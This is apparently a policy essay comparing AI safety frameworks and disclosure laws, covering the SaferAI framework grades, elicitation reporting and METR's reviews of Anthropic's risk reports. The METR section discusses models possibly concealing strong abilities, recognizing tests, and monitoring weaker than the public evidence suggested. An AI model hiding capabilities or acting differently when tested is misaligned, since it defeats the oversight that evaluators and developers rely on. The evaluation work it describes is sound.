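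Safety frameworks contain promises, so they call for a different kind of assessment than the index, which covers facts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

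Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion. They call this the peer ceiling.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying each other. For example, seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and companies can hire an internal auditor if they want one. A framework that combined the best ideas from all 12 would score lowest on analysis and evaluation, the area closest to test results. It would earn only 39% there, which suggests that companies lack know-how as well as willingness.

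The frameworks were weakest where a regulator would most need a firm commitment. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. Many used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as important as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better suited to a company's own planning than to holding it to account. That is a serious criticism of a law like SB 53, under which the state enforces the framework itself. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

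The scores are limited because Stelling and colleagues gave companies credit for making commitments, whether or not they keep them, and because the grading involved judgment. All of them worked at SaferAI, which promotes the kind of risk management that the criteria reward, and one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped develop the benchmark. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also published their reasoning for all 780 grades, so a company can dispute a particular one.

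The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI safeguards, used the EU Code of Practice as the standard for comparing what eight developers had reported about elicitation, the methods used to bring out a model's capabilities during testing. The comparison covered models from 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described at least some of their methods. Anthropic reported results over five attempts for a long virology test, and OpenAI reported results over 12 attempts for hacking challenges. Google gave its models between 10 and 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. For tests of machine-learning research, it listed budgets of 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, each totaling about 32 hours.

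The entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were "Not Mentioned". These companies may have attempted elicitation without describing it publicly. xAI's lack of a public description does not establish a breach of the Code, because signatories owe that description to the AI Office.

Even the better reports had gaps. OpenAI said it used specially trained versions of its model and other techniques "where relevant", but did not specify which tests used them. A reader who saw a reassuring result therefore could not know whether the company had tried its strongest methods.

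No American law required any of this in 2025, so the differences between the developers reflect what each chose to publish. These differences are large enough to make voluntary disclosure look like a poor substitute for a legal duty, but they can't show which kind of duty would work better.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk reports

A rating of published documents can't show what a developer left out. Finding those omissions requires someone to read the unpublished version too. METR, the independent evaluator, has done this several times for Anthropic, whose framework scored highest in the SaferAI study.

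Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue, danger by danger, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, the first being that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. It then lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes. This resembles the reasoned justification that the EU Code demands and goes far beyond what SB 53's text requires. Anthropic redacted the public version.

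METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, first published in May 2026, found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR used some unpublished material in reaching this judgment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or its training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

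Jurkovic and colleagues based part of their assessment on an internal version of the report that the public could not read. Examples in that version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report could therefore have overestimated how well the monitoring worked.

Anthropic and its reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but it matters which of their reasons is correct. If good monitoring keeps a model safe, the next model may be safe too. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, that protection will disappear as models improve.

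The next review involved much more access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, other internal data and interviews with staff. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark measure had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

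In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the public models were consistent with steady progress apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. That reading no longer fits once the unreleased models are added to the graph. Someone who looked only at released models could therefore have been misled even if every public score was accurate.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, applied this evidence to the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought that the report understated the acceleration and that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated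 progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Readers could not check much of METR's evidence because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed much of what METR had found most informative about the speed-up. In a text that uncutnews.ch published in German translation as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal given the stakes. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same files might have disagreed.

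In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable if METR's conclusion is right. It would also apply to any law that required developers to publish the same details.

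METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had redacted parts of the report, and whether METR's findings depended on them. It could also publish its overall conclusions about the risk, including unwelcome ones. Without that freedom, a review of a redacted report would have little value to the public.

METR's independence has limits, however. It takes no payment from AI companies and is funded by donations, but the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers said its feedback had not changed their conclusions. But a company that expected a much worse review could veto publication or never invite a reviewer.

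No disclosure law gave METR its access. SB 53 requires developers to disclose only how far outside evaluators took part, so a developer could state that METR had reviewed its work without mentioning that METR disagreed. The EU Code is better on this point because signatories must provide any available reports from the evaluators.

### Why the results cannot isolate the kind of duty

The figures for these disclosure duties can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Trial sponsors reported 41% of results on time, which is a rate of compliance with a deadline. Among manufacturers, 56% could tell whether their minerals came from the region, but that measures whether an inquiry succeeded, and a manufacturer in the other 44% may have complied fully. Of 391 employers, 18 posted an audit, but the law may never have applied to some of the 391.

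Legislatures also choose the kind of duty to suit the problem. Congress could require trial results because every sponsor that finishes a trial has them. It required only an inquiry into the origin of minerals because many manufacturers did not know where theirs came from. Even if both laws had worked as well as possible, the inquiry would have produced less complete information because of this difference in what companies knew, not because of the form of the law.

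The duties also differ in how hard the information is to obtain and how easily someone can notice that it is missing:

| Duty | Who starts with the information? | Can an outsider tell that something is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinical trial results** | The sponsor | Yes, because the public register shows which trials are due |
| **Conflict minerals** | Suppliers and smelters, often several steps away | Partly, because filings are public but supply chains are not |
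| **Local Law 144** | The employer or its software supplier | Rarely, because employers don't have to announce that they are exempt |
| **SB 53 transparency reports** | The developer, if it ran the test | A missing report, usually; a missing result, hardly ever |

Differences in enforcement further complicate the comparison. The FDA barely enforced an information duty for years, so that duty's poor record may reflect the agency more than the statute. In April 2017, SEC staff announced that they would not recommend action against companies that left the report on their supply-chain investigation out of their conflict minerals filings. The GAO nevertheless found that the next year's filings were much like those of earlier years, so companies had some reason other than the threat of a penalty to keep reporting. Perhaps they had already paid for their tracing systems, or their customers still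 wanted the information.

METR's reviews don't settle the question either. They show that Anthropic's public reports gave a rosier picture than its internal evidence in at least two respects, the strength of its monitoring and the speed of its progress. A strict information duty might have forced Anthropic to disclose both facts, but so might a process duty that gave an outside reviewer full access and the right to publish. Anthropic also let METR review it, and nobody knows whether a similar review of a more secretive developer would find a smaller or much larger gap.

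A better test would hold the companies, the subject and the enforcer constant, and change only the duty. New York may be able to run one after its law takes effect in January 2027, if its new office has the power to make detailed rules. The office could require developers to report the number of attempts, the tools and the budget for cybersecurity tests in the first year, while leaving biological tests under the general duty to summarize. If the cybersecurity sections improved and the biological ones did not, the more detailed rule would be a likely cause, since the same developers would have written both. Comparing New York's reports with California's would be much less useful, because a developer would probably write one report and send it to both states.
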